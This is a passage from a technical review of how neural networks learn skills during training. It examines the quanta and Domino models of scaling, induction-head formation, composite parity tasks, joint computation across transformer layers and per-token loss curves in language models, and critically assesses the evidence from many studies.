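The parameter exponents should equal $\alpha$, and they differ from it by 1.4%, 3.5% and 5.7%. This is close, but each row comes from a single set of runs, and some networks became unstable late in training and temporarily lost performance on tasks they had learned. The data exponents differ from their predicted values by 9.9%, 26.7% and 13.7%, and depend heavily on which part of training is fitted. In the last row, the slope falls by almost a factor of four between the two halves. A curve that bends this much doesn't follow a single power law, so the agreement for data is weak evidence for the prediction.

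### Quanta from a network that names numbers

Parity tasks come with known parts. Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in an ordinary three-layer transformer, which they had trained on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". Their method has four steps:

1. At many checkpoints, calculate how much the training update lowers the loss on each predicted word. This is approximately the learning rate times the overlap between that word's gradient and the gradient of the total loss.
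2. Approximate the resulting table, with one row per prediction and one column per moment in training, by a sum of patterns. Each pattern consists of a list of the predictions it helps and a curve that shows when it helps them. A prediction is either on the list or not.
3. Stop adding patterns when the next one would explain less than 3% of the variation in its layer. This left 13 candidate quanta.
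4. Build a smaller network in which every candidate has its own switch and its own outputs, and fit it to the original network's checkpoints.

The smaller network had 35.7% of the original's parameters. It chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time when both networks saw the correct preceding words. When they had to write whole names unaided, the smaller network got 45.7% right and the original got 70.3%.

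The 13 on-or-off patterns explained 45 to 53% of the variation in the three layers, while 13 unrestricted patterns explained 75 to 79%. This gap may be the most informative result. About a fifth of the measured effects were negative, meaning that an update made a prediction worse, and the method's patterns cannot represent this. Much of what happened in training therefore can't be described as quanta switching on.

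The order in which the model learned patterns fits the prediction better. Minniti and colleagues estimated each pattern's complexity by counting the groups of MLP weights that took part in learning it. Patterns with a lower estimated priority tended to come later, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.78 for three choices of the stopping threshold. All three correlations come from one training run, so they are not independent confirmations.

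In a further experiment, they wrote a program for naming numbers, turned it into a network of 20 quanta, and trained a transformer both to name numbers and to imitate that network's internal signals. This raised the transformer's accuracy from 84.9% to 94.7%. The result suggests that the structure helps a network that is given it, but not that ordinary training finds it.

### Skills that compete for the same weights

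A network can also learn skills in order of frequency because learning one skill interferes with learning another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network with Adam on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rare task would have taken ten times as long, but it took only about twice as long. Rapid progress on it started just as the network finished learning the frequent task. They call this the Domino effect and explain it with three models, each a simplification of the one before.

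**The Geometry model** gives each skill a direction in the space of weights. The skill's level $s_i$ is the distance that training has moved the weights in that direction, and the loss is $\sum_i p_i(1-s_i)^2$. If the directions are perpendicular, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=2p_i\,(1-s_i)$$

so the skills do not affect one another, and learning time is proportional to $1/p_i$. Under SignGD, the frequent skill's larger gradient decides the sign of nearly every weight's update until that skill is almost complete, and only then does the rare skill get its turn. Adam falls between the two.

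**The Resource model** leaves out the individual weights and lets the skills divide them in proportion to the strength of their gradients. If $u_i=1-s_i$ is the part of skill $i$ still missing, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0}$$

where $N_0$ stands for resources lost to noise. With two skills and $N_0=0$, a skill that is ten times rarer takes 1.7 times as long to reach 90%. One that is a thousand times rarer takes only 2.1 times as long.

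The **Domino model** is the extreme case, in which skill frequencies differ so much that the network learns skills strictly one at a time, each taking the same time $t_0$. It finishes the $n$-th skill at time $nt_0$, so the loss falls as a power law in training steps with exponent $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

Liu and colleagues tested the competition more directly by training networks to output both $x^2$ and $y^2$, where $y$ was zero 99% of the time. In almost all of the 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn $y^2$ as $x^2$. When they split the network into two halves with no connections between them, it learned both in about the same time in most runs. In this report's terms, the two squares are separately useful in both designs but separately acquired only in the split one.

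Whether SignGD removes delays depends on how the skills are distributed across the weights, so this result need not contradict the earlier finding that it does. Liu and colleagues minimised a sum of four squared terms with very different importance. SignGD reduced all four at the same pace when each term had its own weight, but one after another when every weight affected all four.

Published scaling laws do not show whether the quanta or the Domino model is more accurate. DeepMind's 2022 fits for its Chinchilla language models gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis gave 0.34 and 0.37. If $\alpha=0.34$, the quanta model predicts 0.25 for data and the Domino model predicts 0.34, so the original fit is closer to the quanta model and the reanalysis is closer to the Domino model. Both models predict an exponent of zero if frequencies fall as $1/k$. The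 Geometry model still predicts about 0.34 for parameters in that case, when skills outnumber weights and their directions overlap.

### Smooth scaling without sudden steps

A power law in the total loss is no evidence that its parts arrive suddenly. Suppose that each quantum's contribution fades gradually, as $e^{-p_kt}$. The total is then

$$\sum_k p_k\,e^{-p_kt}\;\propto\; t^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

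which has the same exponent as before. For $\alpha=0.4$, the total is only about 10% lower than if each quantum arrived all at once at time $1/p_k$. The exponent depends on how often the skills are needed, and any learning curve that is a function of $p_kt$ and fades fast enough gives the same one, including the S-curves in the skill model of Nam and colleagues.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain learning without assuming all-or-nothing skills. In their model, a task consists of many features of decreasing strength, and a network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest product of task frequency and feature strength. For example, two tasks might have frequencies of 92% and 8%, each with features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The products for the common task's first three features are 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10, all above the rare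 task's highest product of 0.08. A network with room for three features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, while one with room for four also learns the rare task's first feature.

Huang and colleagues also tested this in real pretraining by adding two artificial tasks, at controlled frequencies, to the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, and only the larger models learned the rarest. Learning tasks in order of frequency, as in the 64-task experiment, therefore doesn't show that the skills are discrete. Loss on a task was also higher when its examples came a hundred at a time every hundred batches than when one came in every batch. Demand is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute it to forgetting, because updates for common text can undo progress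 on a rare task before its next examples arrive.

Another possibility is that larger networks mostly do the same things more accurately. Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, trained networks with one hidden layer to compute $y=x^2$, a task with no obvious list of subtasks. With a smooth activation function, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the width. Their explanation is that a wide network contains many lucky subnetworks, each of which solves the whole task fairly well, and that the output layer averages them. In the terms used here, these are redundant circuits. If $n$ of them have independent errors with mean square $e^2$, the average has

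$$\text{loss}=\frac{e^2}{n}$$

Errors that they all share would not cancel, and the loss would level off.

They checked this by comparing one network's loss with the loss predicted for the average of two networks half as wide. At a width of 2, the single network did much better, so its units were working together. At widths of 20 and 40, it did no better than the averaged pair. Liu and Tegmark now describe their theory as questionable but stand by the measurements. If averaging also governs the loss of language models, whose width grows roughly as the cube root of their parameter count, the parameter exponent would be 1/3. That is close to the Chinchilla value, though they leave open whether this is a coincidence.

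More recent work finds a similar pattern for depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that part of a language model's loss is inversely proportional to its number of layers, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) attributes this to the nonlinearity of attention. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu proposes a different cause for width: networks represent many more features than they have dimensions, and the resulting interference adds a loss inversely proportional to the width.

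The shape of the data can also produce power laws. Liu and Tegmark recount an argument by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan about inputs that vary in $d$ independent ways. A network with $N$ parameters can fit about $N$ points on a grid, spaced about $N^{-1/d}$ apart. Between grid points, a piecewise linear function is wrong by about the spacing squared, so its mean squared error falls as $N^{-4/d}$. An exponent of 0.34 would require $d\approx12$. The network becomes more accurate everywhere at once, rather than learning separate skills one by one. In the $x^2$ experiments, the error of networks with a piecewise linear activation followed this law at small widths, then fell more slowly, as $1/N$, at larger widths.

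*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to predicting real exponents. It measures how fast the correlation between two tokens in a text falls with their distance, and how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. From these measurements it predicts how the loss falls with more data, without adjusting any parameters, and the predictions match GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on two text collections. The quanta theory has no comparable success on natural language, but the accuracy of these predictions doesn't rule out quanta, since a network could learn to use longer contexts by acquiring discrete skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* explains both the geometric law and the learning of discrete subtasks with power-law frequencies as special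 cases of one model of the data.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Learning times can distinguish the quanta model from the Domino model only if the task frequencies make their predictions differ. The quanta model predicts that a task's learning time is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is its frequency, and the Domino model predicts that it is proportional to the task's frequency rank $r$. In the experiment with 64 tasks, frequencies were proportional to $1/r$, so the two predictions coincide. For the 500 parity problems with $\alpha=0.4$, the Domino model predicts learning times proportional to $p^{-0.71}$ and the quanta model predicts $p^{-1}$. The measured scaling was $p^{-0.81}$, between the two predictions, which is consistent with Adam's intermediate behaviour.

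Removing the frequent skills from the training data would be a cleaner test. If the network learns each skill independently, it should learn a rare skill after the same number of steps as before, as long as each batch contains the same number of examples of that skill. If skills compete, it should learn the rare skill much sooner. If the rare skill depends on one of the removed skills, the network should learn it later or not at all.

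Repeating Liu and Tegmark's comparison on language models, separately for common and rare skills, could show what extra width does. If a full-width network is better mainly because it averages more subnetworks, two half-width networks averaged together should do about as well. But if both lack a rare quantum, their average will lack it too.

It is harder to establish whether a skill is discrete. Michaud and colleagues suggested training several networks of each size from different starting weights, since a sharp drop in one series of models could be noise. But the average loss over these runs can mislead, because sudden drops at different times average out to a smooth curve. The spread of the individual losses at a fixed point in training is more informative. If the skill is discrete, some runs will have learned it and others won't, with few in between, whereas if it develops gradually, most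 runs should have partly learned it.

Even if the loss dropped suddenly in every run, the skill may have been growing during the plateau, as in the rank-1 model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that internal features grew gradually in networks that then suddenly mastered a whole task.

Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that testing on small artificial tasks instead of natural language has limits. Naming numbers follows a short, known procedure, and parity may be unusual in that a network can learn it in one coordinated change. They leave open whether more complex skills develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines. Michaud and colleagues likewise thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns is discrete.

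## Whether later components connect earlier ones

Networks often learn skills in a fixed order, but the later skills may owe nothing to the earlier ones. A rare skill with its own weights can arrive after a common one simply because fewer examples need it. A connecting component has to meet two stricter conditions:

1. It reads the earlier part, so changing that part's output changes what the component computes.
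2. Its learning depends on the earlier part, so without that part, training would find the component much later or not at all.

Researchers can test whether a later part uses an earlier part's output by altering that output in the finished network. To test whether learning the later part depended on the earlier one, they have to intervene during training, either by withholding the earlier part or by supplying it in advance. Other components pass only one of these tests, but under the multiplying rule the distance part of the parcel network passes both, because it scales the size part's output and can't start growing until the size part has.

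### Parities built from smaller parities

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested how a network learns a combined task when the simpler tasks that make it up are left out of training. Each input contains 64 random bits and four switches, and each switch selects its own four bits. When one switch is on, the network must give the parity of that switch's four bits. When all four are on, it must give the parity of all 16 selected bits, which equals the parity of the four smaller answers.

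They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on the four small tasks and the composite in equal shares. Of these, 27 learned the composite within $2\times10^9$ examples, typically within $2\times10^8$. None of 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it within $2\times10^9$. Since a fifth of the mixed examples were composites, a typical successful network had seen at most about $4\times10^7$ of them, a fiftieth of what the networks trained on the composite alone saw.

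Computing a single small parity never lowers the loss on the composite task, because knowing the parity of only some of the bits doesn't help predict the parity of all of them. It does lower the loss on the corresponding small task.

The experiment shows that learning the composite task depends on the parts, but not that a later component uses the parts' outputs. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. However, 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite, though much more slowly, and they have no second hidden layer to combine finished answers. As the researchers point out, some of the benefit must come from something other than this combining step.

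The small tasks probably also help the network find which bits matter. There are about $4.9\times10^{14}$ ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The leap of Abbe and colleagues reflects this kind of help, because it counts how many new positions a network has to find at once, whether or not the network reuses a finished answer. Learning a later part can therefore depend on an earlier part whose output the later part never uses.

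Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, analyse a different way for parts to speed up learning. Their learner makes $T$ yes-or-no choices in a row and updates its weights only if all $T$ are right. A guessing learner rarely succeeds, so the time to learn one basic skill grows roughly as $2^{T-2}/(T-2)$. A composite task blends the outputs of several skills using adjustable mixing weights. If $T=8$ and the learner has mastered the skills, but its mixing weights point 60° away from the right direction, it gets each choice right two thirds of the time and all eight right in 3.9% of attempts. Guessing gets all eight right in only 0.4% of attempts, so the skilled learner receives ten times as many updates. The model assumes that the composite task draws on the earlier skills, because it gives each skill its own network and lets the composite only blend their outputs.

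### Parents and shortcuts

In the parity trees of Minniti and colleagues, the answer to a root task is the parity of its own bits. The answer to every other task is the NAND of its parent's answer and the parity of its own bits. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise.

If both inputs are fair, independent bits, a network's lowest possible loss depends on how many of them it knows:

| Inputs known | Calculation | Loss in bits |
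|---|---|---|
| Neither | $-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14$ | 0.81 |
| One | $\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times1$ | 0.5 |
| Both | | 0 |

The middle row averages two cases. If the known input is 0, the answer is certainly 1, and if the known input is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

To look for this staircase, they trained a network on 32 tasks. Each task combined a private bit with a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. In the task they single out, the network's response to the private bit passed 80% of full strength at step 750, and its response to the shared parity passed 80% at step 12,550. Between those steps, the loss stayed near 0.5 bits.

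The staircase shows that two pieces of information arrived separately, but not that one builds on the other. Write each input as $u$ or $v$, with $+1$ for a bit of 0 and $-1$ for a bit of 1. The answer is then

$$y=\tfrac34+\tfrac14\,(u+v-uv)$$

Each input has its own term, so each lowers the loss without the other. The shared parity could have been learned first, and it probably came later because three bits are harder to find than one. Minniti and colleagues also caution that this single run doesn't show the network computes the two inputs internally and then combines them.

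In a second experiment, they varied how often the network met child tasks compared with parent tasks. The counts cover 96 parent–child pairs over three runs:

| Frequency of child tasks relative to parent tasks | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

When child tasks were five times as common, the network usually learned a child task before its parent, by finding a direct route from the bits to the child's answer. The loss curves agree with this reading. A reconstruction that assumes every task is learned directly missed the measured loss by 0.070 bits, while one that assumes each child is learned only after its parent missed it by 0.136. At a ratio of 1.1 the two reconstructions are the same, so learning the parent first is consistent with reuse but doesn't prove it.

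The functions were the same throughout, so whether a network learns a parent before its child depends partly on the data. NAND also makes shortcuts easy, because a child's answer is 1 whenever its own parity is 0, whatever the parent's answer. In a separate hierarchy of 60 tasks, a task's learning time was almost inversely proportional to its frequency, and each extra level multiplied learning time by only 1.14. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that depth slows learning slightly, not as evidence of strict prerequisites.

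### A proof for training one layer at a time

A task can be designed so that both conditions hold. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies an artificial language in which each text is generated from a label. One of $m$ possible rules rewrites the label as a group of $s$ symbols, further rules rewrite each of those symbols in the same way, and after $L$ rounds there are $s^L$ tokens. A network has to recover the label from the tokens alone.

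A convolutional network with $L$ layers can provably learn the task from roughly $m^L$ examples. The researchers who introduced the task conjectured that a shallow network needs about $m^{s^L}$, but this has not been proved. With $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=4$, and ignoring other factors, these estimates are 256 and 4.3 billion examples.

The proof relies on synonyms, which are different groups of tokens that come from the same symbol. Replacing a group with a synonym doesn't change the probability of each label, so a layer that learns to predict the label from one group gives all of its synonyms nearly the same output. The next layer receives something close to the hidden symbols and can repeat the procedure one level higher. At the bottom level, replacing a group with one that isn't a synonym changes the label's probabilities by only about $m^{-L/2}$. Averaging over $N$ examples leaves noise of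 about $1/\sqrt N$, so $N$ has to be of order $m^L$ before the difference is detectable.

The procedure requires three things:

- The label has to correlate with the lower-level parts, so that a lower layer can learn something before the higher ones have learned anything.
- The lower layer must not fit aspects of the target that belong to higher levels.
- Fitting the label has to produce features that the next layer can use.

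The 16-bit parity fails the first requirement when its parts are missing from the data, because no small parity correlates with the composite answer.

Ren and colleagues train the layers one at a time, from the input upwards. They train each layer by predicting the label directly from its output, ignoring the layers above, which reduces each stage to a regression with a single best solution. They also build the grouping of tokens into the architecture. Their theorem therefore shows that later layers can build on earlier ones under these conditions, but not that they do so in ordinary training, which updates all layers at once. They contrast their result with earlier work on deep quadratic functions, where training the higher layers helps correct errors in what a lower layer first learned.

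### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-studied candidate for a connecting component in transformers. It continues a repeated passage using information from a previous-token head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how the two connect. Suppose a text contains A B C and later A B again. In an earlier layer, the previous-token head records at the position of C that B came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B uses that record to find the position preceded by B, and copies C from there towards the output.

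Without that record, the later head has nothing to match. Analyses of trained circuits confirm that it depends on previous-token heads, so the reading condition is well supported.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each example showed two labelled handwritten characters, then a third that matched one of them, and the network had to give the matching character's label. The labels changed at random between examples, so memorising them didn't help. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, as the network guessed between the two labels shown, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

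They then supplied parts of the circuit from the start of training by fixing those parts' activity at the correct values, a method they call clamping. The tests used a network with one active head in its second layer:

| Supplied from the start | How the rest of the circuit learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a fall in loss lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The positions the previous-token head reads | Much the same |
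| Everything the first layer does | A plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | A nearly smooth decline |
| The first layer and matching | A smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three pieces have to come together: the first layer, the matching step and the copying step. They extend the rank-1 matrix model to three vectors, with the loss

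$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{ijk}\big(a^*_ib^*_jc^*_k-a_ib_jc_k\big)^2$$

where the stars mark the targets. Suppose that all three vectors already point in the right directions, with strengths of 0.1 and a target of 1. The product then takes 9.1 units of time to reach one half, compared with 2.3 for two factors and 0.6 for one, so each finished vector that a researcher supplies shortens the wait.

The pieces in this experiment all depend on one another. Copying speeds up the learning of matching as much as the first layer does, and none of the three solves the task alone. By the partial-credit test, the circuit is close to atomic, and no later piece builds on a finished earlier one. In the Pythia language models, by contrast, Dong found that the previous-token head appears first and is useful by itself. Whether one part of an induction head is learned first, as the learning condition requires, therefore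 depends on whether the previous-token head alone helps predict the training data.

The separate pieces do explain how the data affect timing. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters, matching became slower to learn but copying didn't, and increasing the number of labels slowed only the learning of copying.

The two-part description is also simplified, because several heads can fill each role. In a full network with eight heads in its second layer, the strongest induction head reached 98% accuracy alone, and the others together reached about 98% without it. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads well enough to beat chance.

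### A later strategy that helps an earlier one

A follow-up experiment shows that the order in which strategies appear can be misleading. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave each of 12,800 characters a permanent label. The network could still copy the label from the matching character on display. It could also memorize each character's label and find that label among those on display, regardless of which character it accompanied. Networks copied at first, and then the memory strategy gradually replaced copying.

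Both strategies use the same second layer. Over time, the heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, while the second layer hardly changed. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints barely changed the network's behaviour, except at the very start of training.

Singh and colleagues found that the memory strategy, which eventually takes over, helps the network learn the copying strategy that appears first. When they trained a network on a task that only copying could solve, it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer and output weights of a network that had ended up with the memory strategy, it learned to copy quickly. Those weights came from a run that had once used copying, which could have explained the benefit, so they repeated the test with weights from a run in which only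 the memory strategy could work. Weights saved after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

They reproduce the sequence with four vectors:

$$L=\big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The first bracket represents the copying strategy, and the next factor represents the memory strategy. They share $b$ and $c$, which stand for the second layer, and the last term raises the loss if the network keeps both $a$ and $d$. Because $d$ is eight times as long as $a$, it takes longer to learn, so $a$ grows first. When $\mu$ is positive, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero, so $a$ later shrinks. With $\mu=0$, copying would last. Singh and colleagues tested this in transformers by showing exactly the same image of the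 character twice, which made copying easier, and the copying strategy persisted.

The memory strategy also shows that a later layer can use an earlier layer's output without needing it to learn the strategy. When the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the keys that the second layer uses for matching, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, with chance at 50%. Yet a transformer with a single layer can learn the same strategy, so ablating the finished network would wrongly suggest that learning it requires an earlier layer.

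### The order of skills in language models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* looks for a common order in which language models learn tasks, using checkpoints of public models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 are composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold (80% in the main comparison).

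The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The paper's text mentions only nine models, which would form 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Without that model, the average is 0.82. An appendix compares some pairs on as many as 107 tasks instead of 91.

The choice of threshold matters more. When a task counts as learned once a model reaches a given fraction of its own best accuracy, the average correlation falls to about 0.5. The paper attributes this to weak models, which can reach half of their own best score without being able to do the task. But fixed thresholds also make agreement easier, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place in its ranking, so if two models fail at the same tasks, their rankings of those tasks match.

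Composites appeared no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 comparisons. They appeared before one component in 19 and before both in 3. The paper presents this as evidence for a compositional order, but doesn't claim that its task design matches the model's internal parts.

The same order would appear without any dependence in learning. Suppose that a model learns two components independently and solves the composite whenever it gets both right. If the errors are independent too, the composite's accuracy is

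$$p_{12}(t)=p_1(t)\,p_2(t)\le\min\{p_1(t),\,p_2(t)\}$$

so it can never pass a threshold before either component does. When both components reach 80%, the composite is at 64%, and it reaches 80% only when they are at 89%. If each component follows a logistic curve that takes 200 billion tokens to rise from 10% to 90%, the composite crosses the threshold about 34 billion tokens after them. The checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, so the delay would often be visible.

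This simple model predicts that all 76 comparisons come out in order, apart from noise. Only 54 did, so the ordering gives no evidence for connecting components beyond what multiplication already explains. The 22 exceptions suggest that a network can solve a composite without the component skill as the tests measure it. All three cases in which a composite preceded both components involve naming a first letter. For example, a network that has to give only the first letter of a French translation doesn't need to know the whole word.

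The paper's other main result has the same weakness. The paper represents each task by the model's average internal activity when it answers correctly, and predicts a composite's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.11 when the predictions used both simple and composite tasks, and 0.24 when they used only simple tasks. The paper concludes that composites share something that their components lack. This could be a connecting step, but if a composite's accuracy were the product of its components' accuracies, it would also be lower than theirs, and predictions from simple tasks would be too high. The correlation between predicted and actual curves, which such a shift doesn't affect, worsened much less than the error did, and improved slightly for two models.

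It would be better to compare each composite's curve with the product of its components' curves. A composite curve that rises later than the product would suggest a joining step that takes time to learn, and one that rises earlier would suggest a shortcut. To show that the components help the model learn the composite, researchers would still have to withhold the components from training, as in the parity experiment.

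### Computation that layers produce only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure reading between whole layers without naming any skills. Each transformer layer adds an update $g_i(h)$ to the current state $h$. For two layers, they compare the later layer's update with and without the earlier one:

$$U_{\{1,2\}}(h)=g_2\big(h+g_1(h)\big)-g_2(h)$$

If the later layer ignores what the earlier one wrote, this is zero. For a larger set of layers $T$, let $F^S(h)$ be the state after running only the layers in $S$. Then

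$$U_T(h)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,F^S(h)$$

For three layers, the calculation takes the result of all three, subtracts the results of the three pairs, adds back the results of the three single layers, and subtracts the input. The remainder is the part that no smaller set of layers accounts for.

Kim and Lim divide the size of $U_T$ by the size of the last layer's actual update and average over sets of neighbouring layers. They compared the first available checkpoint with the last in seven models, including these two:

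| Layers in the set | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, start of training | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1.4B, end | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| Amber-7B, first checkpoint | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Amber-7B, end | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The values can exceed 1 because they are not shares of the update. They rose for every set size in all seven models. In Pythia-1.4B, they stayed near their starting level until the model had been trained on about 2 billion tokens.

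The models also rely on this joint computation. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing the three-layer component multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 809, while removing a random direction of the same size only doubled it. The loss increased by 6.7 and 0.7, respectively. Removing the joint component raised perplexity more than removing the random direction in all 35 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For sets of four layers in Amber, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

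These results are good evidence that later layers use the output of earlier ones, but they don't identify connecting components. If each layer were a matrix, with $g_i(h)=G_ih$, the formula would reduce to $U_T(h)=G_k\cdots G_2G_1h$, the path that runs through every layer in the set. Almost any stack of layers, even an untrained one, has such a path. In untrained models, the path's contribution shrinks with each extra layer, and training removes this decline. Part of the rise may come from the method, since skipping layers gives the later ones inputs they never received during training.

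Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers, so a previous-token head and an induction head several layers apart would fall outside most of their sets. They also leave open whether joint computation makes new capabilities possible or develops as a model acquires them. They suggest testing this by tracking both over the same training run, or by varying how many sequential steps a task requires.

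## What loss curves of language models reveal

A smooth loss curve is consistent with both many sudden steps and gradual learning, as the comparison between the quanta theory and its rivals showed. A single visible drop can also come from more than one sub-solution. Suppose two sub-solutions each lower the loss by the same amount along a logistic S-curve, and each takes 10,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its effect. If their midpoints are less than about 6,000 steps apart, the combined curve has a single steepest point and looks like one drop.

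Researchers have therefore split the loss curve into parts. They first measured particular skills alongside it, then tracked the loss on individual tokens, and most recently divided each token's loss by direction in weight space.

### A drop with two stages

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a steep drop in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanked-out words. It came between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps in every run. Alongside the loss they tracked how well the attention heads linked each word to its grammatical partner, such as an adjective to its noun. They also tested how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They dated a change in any such measure $f$ by its sharpest bend:

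$$\text{break}(f)=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

The attention measure changed slope at the start of the drop in loss and soon levelled off. The grammar score changed slope later, while the loss was still falling, so the single drop contained at least two changes.

To find out how the two were related, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention to grammatical partners:

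| Attention to grammatical partners | Loss after 100,000 steps | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the sudden rise in the grammar score never occurred. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern. But the penalty also keeps the model from using the words it needs for grammar, so it could prevent the rise even if the pattern and the ability were parts of one circuit.

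The penalised models had their own early drop in loss, at about 6,000 steps, which suggests they had found another strategy. Lifting the penalty before that point made the attention pattern form sooner and more strongly. When the penalty was lifted long afterwards, the pattern did not make its usual jump, and lifting it during the early drop produced the worst models. The two strategies seem to have competed, so the models did not learn either one separately. The brief penalty's small advantage faded with longer training.

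### One curve per token

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) tracked the loss on a million individual tokens through five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model. Many tokens had sudden drops in loss, and many had sudden rises. The runs used different starting weights and data orders, yet the curves for a given token were very similar across runs. In the median case, a token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

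Chang and colleagues argue that the particular examples in a batch can't cause such repeatable changes, so the model must have reached a state that made them possible. They take this as evidence that some abilities depend on earlier ones. Drops have a simpler explanation. As in the rank-1 matrix model, a sub-solution can grow during a plateau without visibly changing the loss, then lower it at a predictable time without help from any other sub-solution. Rises are harder to explain this way, because a sub-solution that only improves can't worsen the predictions of its own tokens. Of 269 tokens that ended with very low loss despite a great deal of forgetting during training, 92% had a sudden rise that the model later reversed. Each of those rises exceeded 2.5 bits, so the probability of the right token fell by a factor of more than five.

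An early drop in loss doesn't always mean the model has learned something. Chang and colleagues picked out 122 tokens that were very improbable given the four tokens before them and that seemed to be among the first learned. For 96% of them, the model never improved on random guessing by more than 5%.

One reason for the rises is the models' general progress. Their predictions first resembled plain word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, and so on up to sequences of five. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the same progression in 1,418 model checkpoints. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two architectures that aren't transformers. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined. A common word in an unusual place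 can therefore lose probability when the model stops relying on frequency. The later strategy partly replaces the earlier one in the model's behaviour, but the earlier circuit may still be present and outweighed by others.

The largest study of this kind is also the most favourable to sudden steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, analysed more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

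$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{end}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\big]$$

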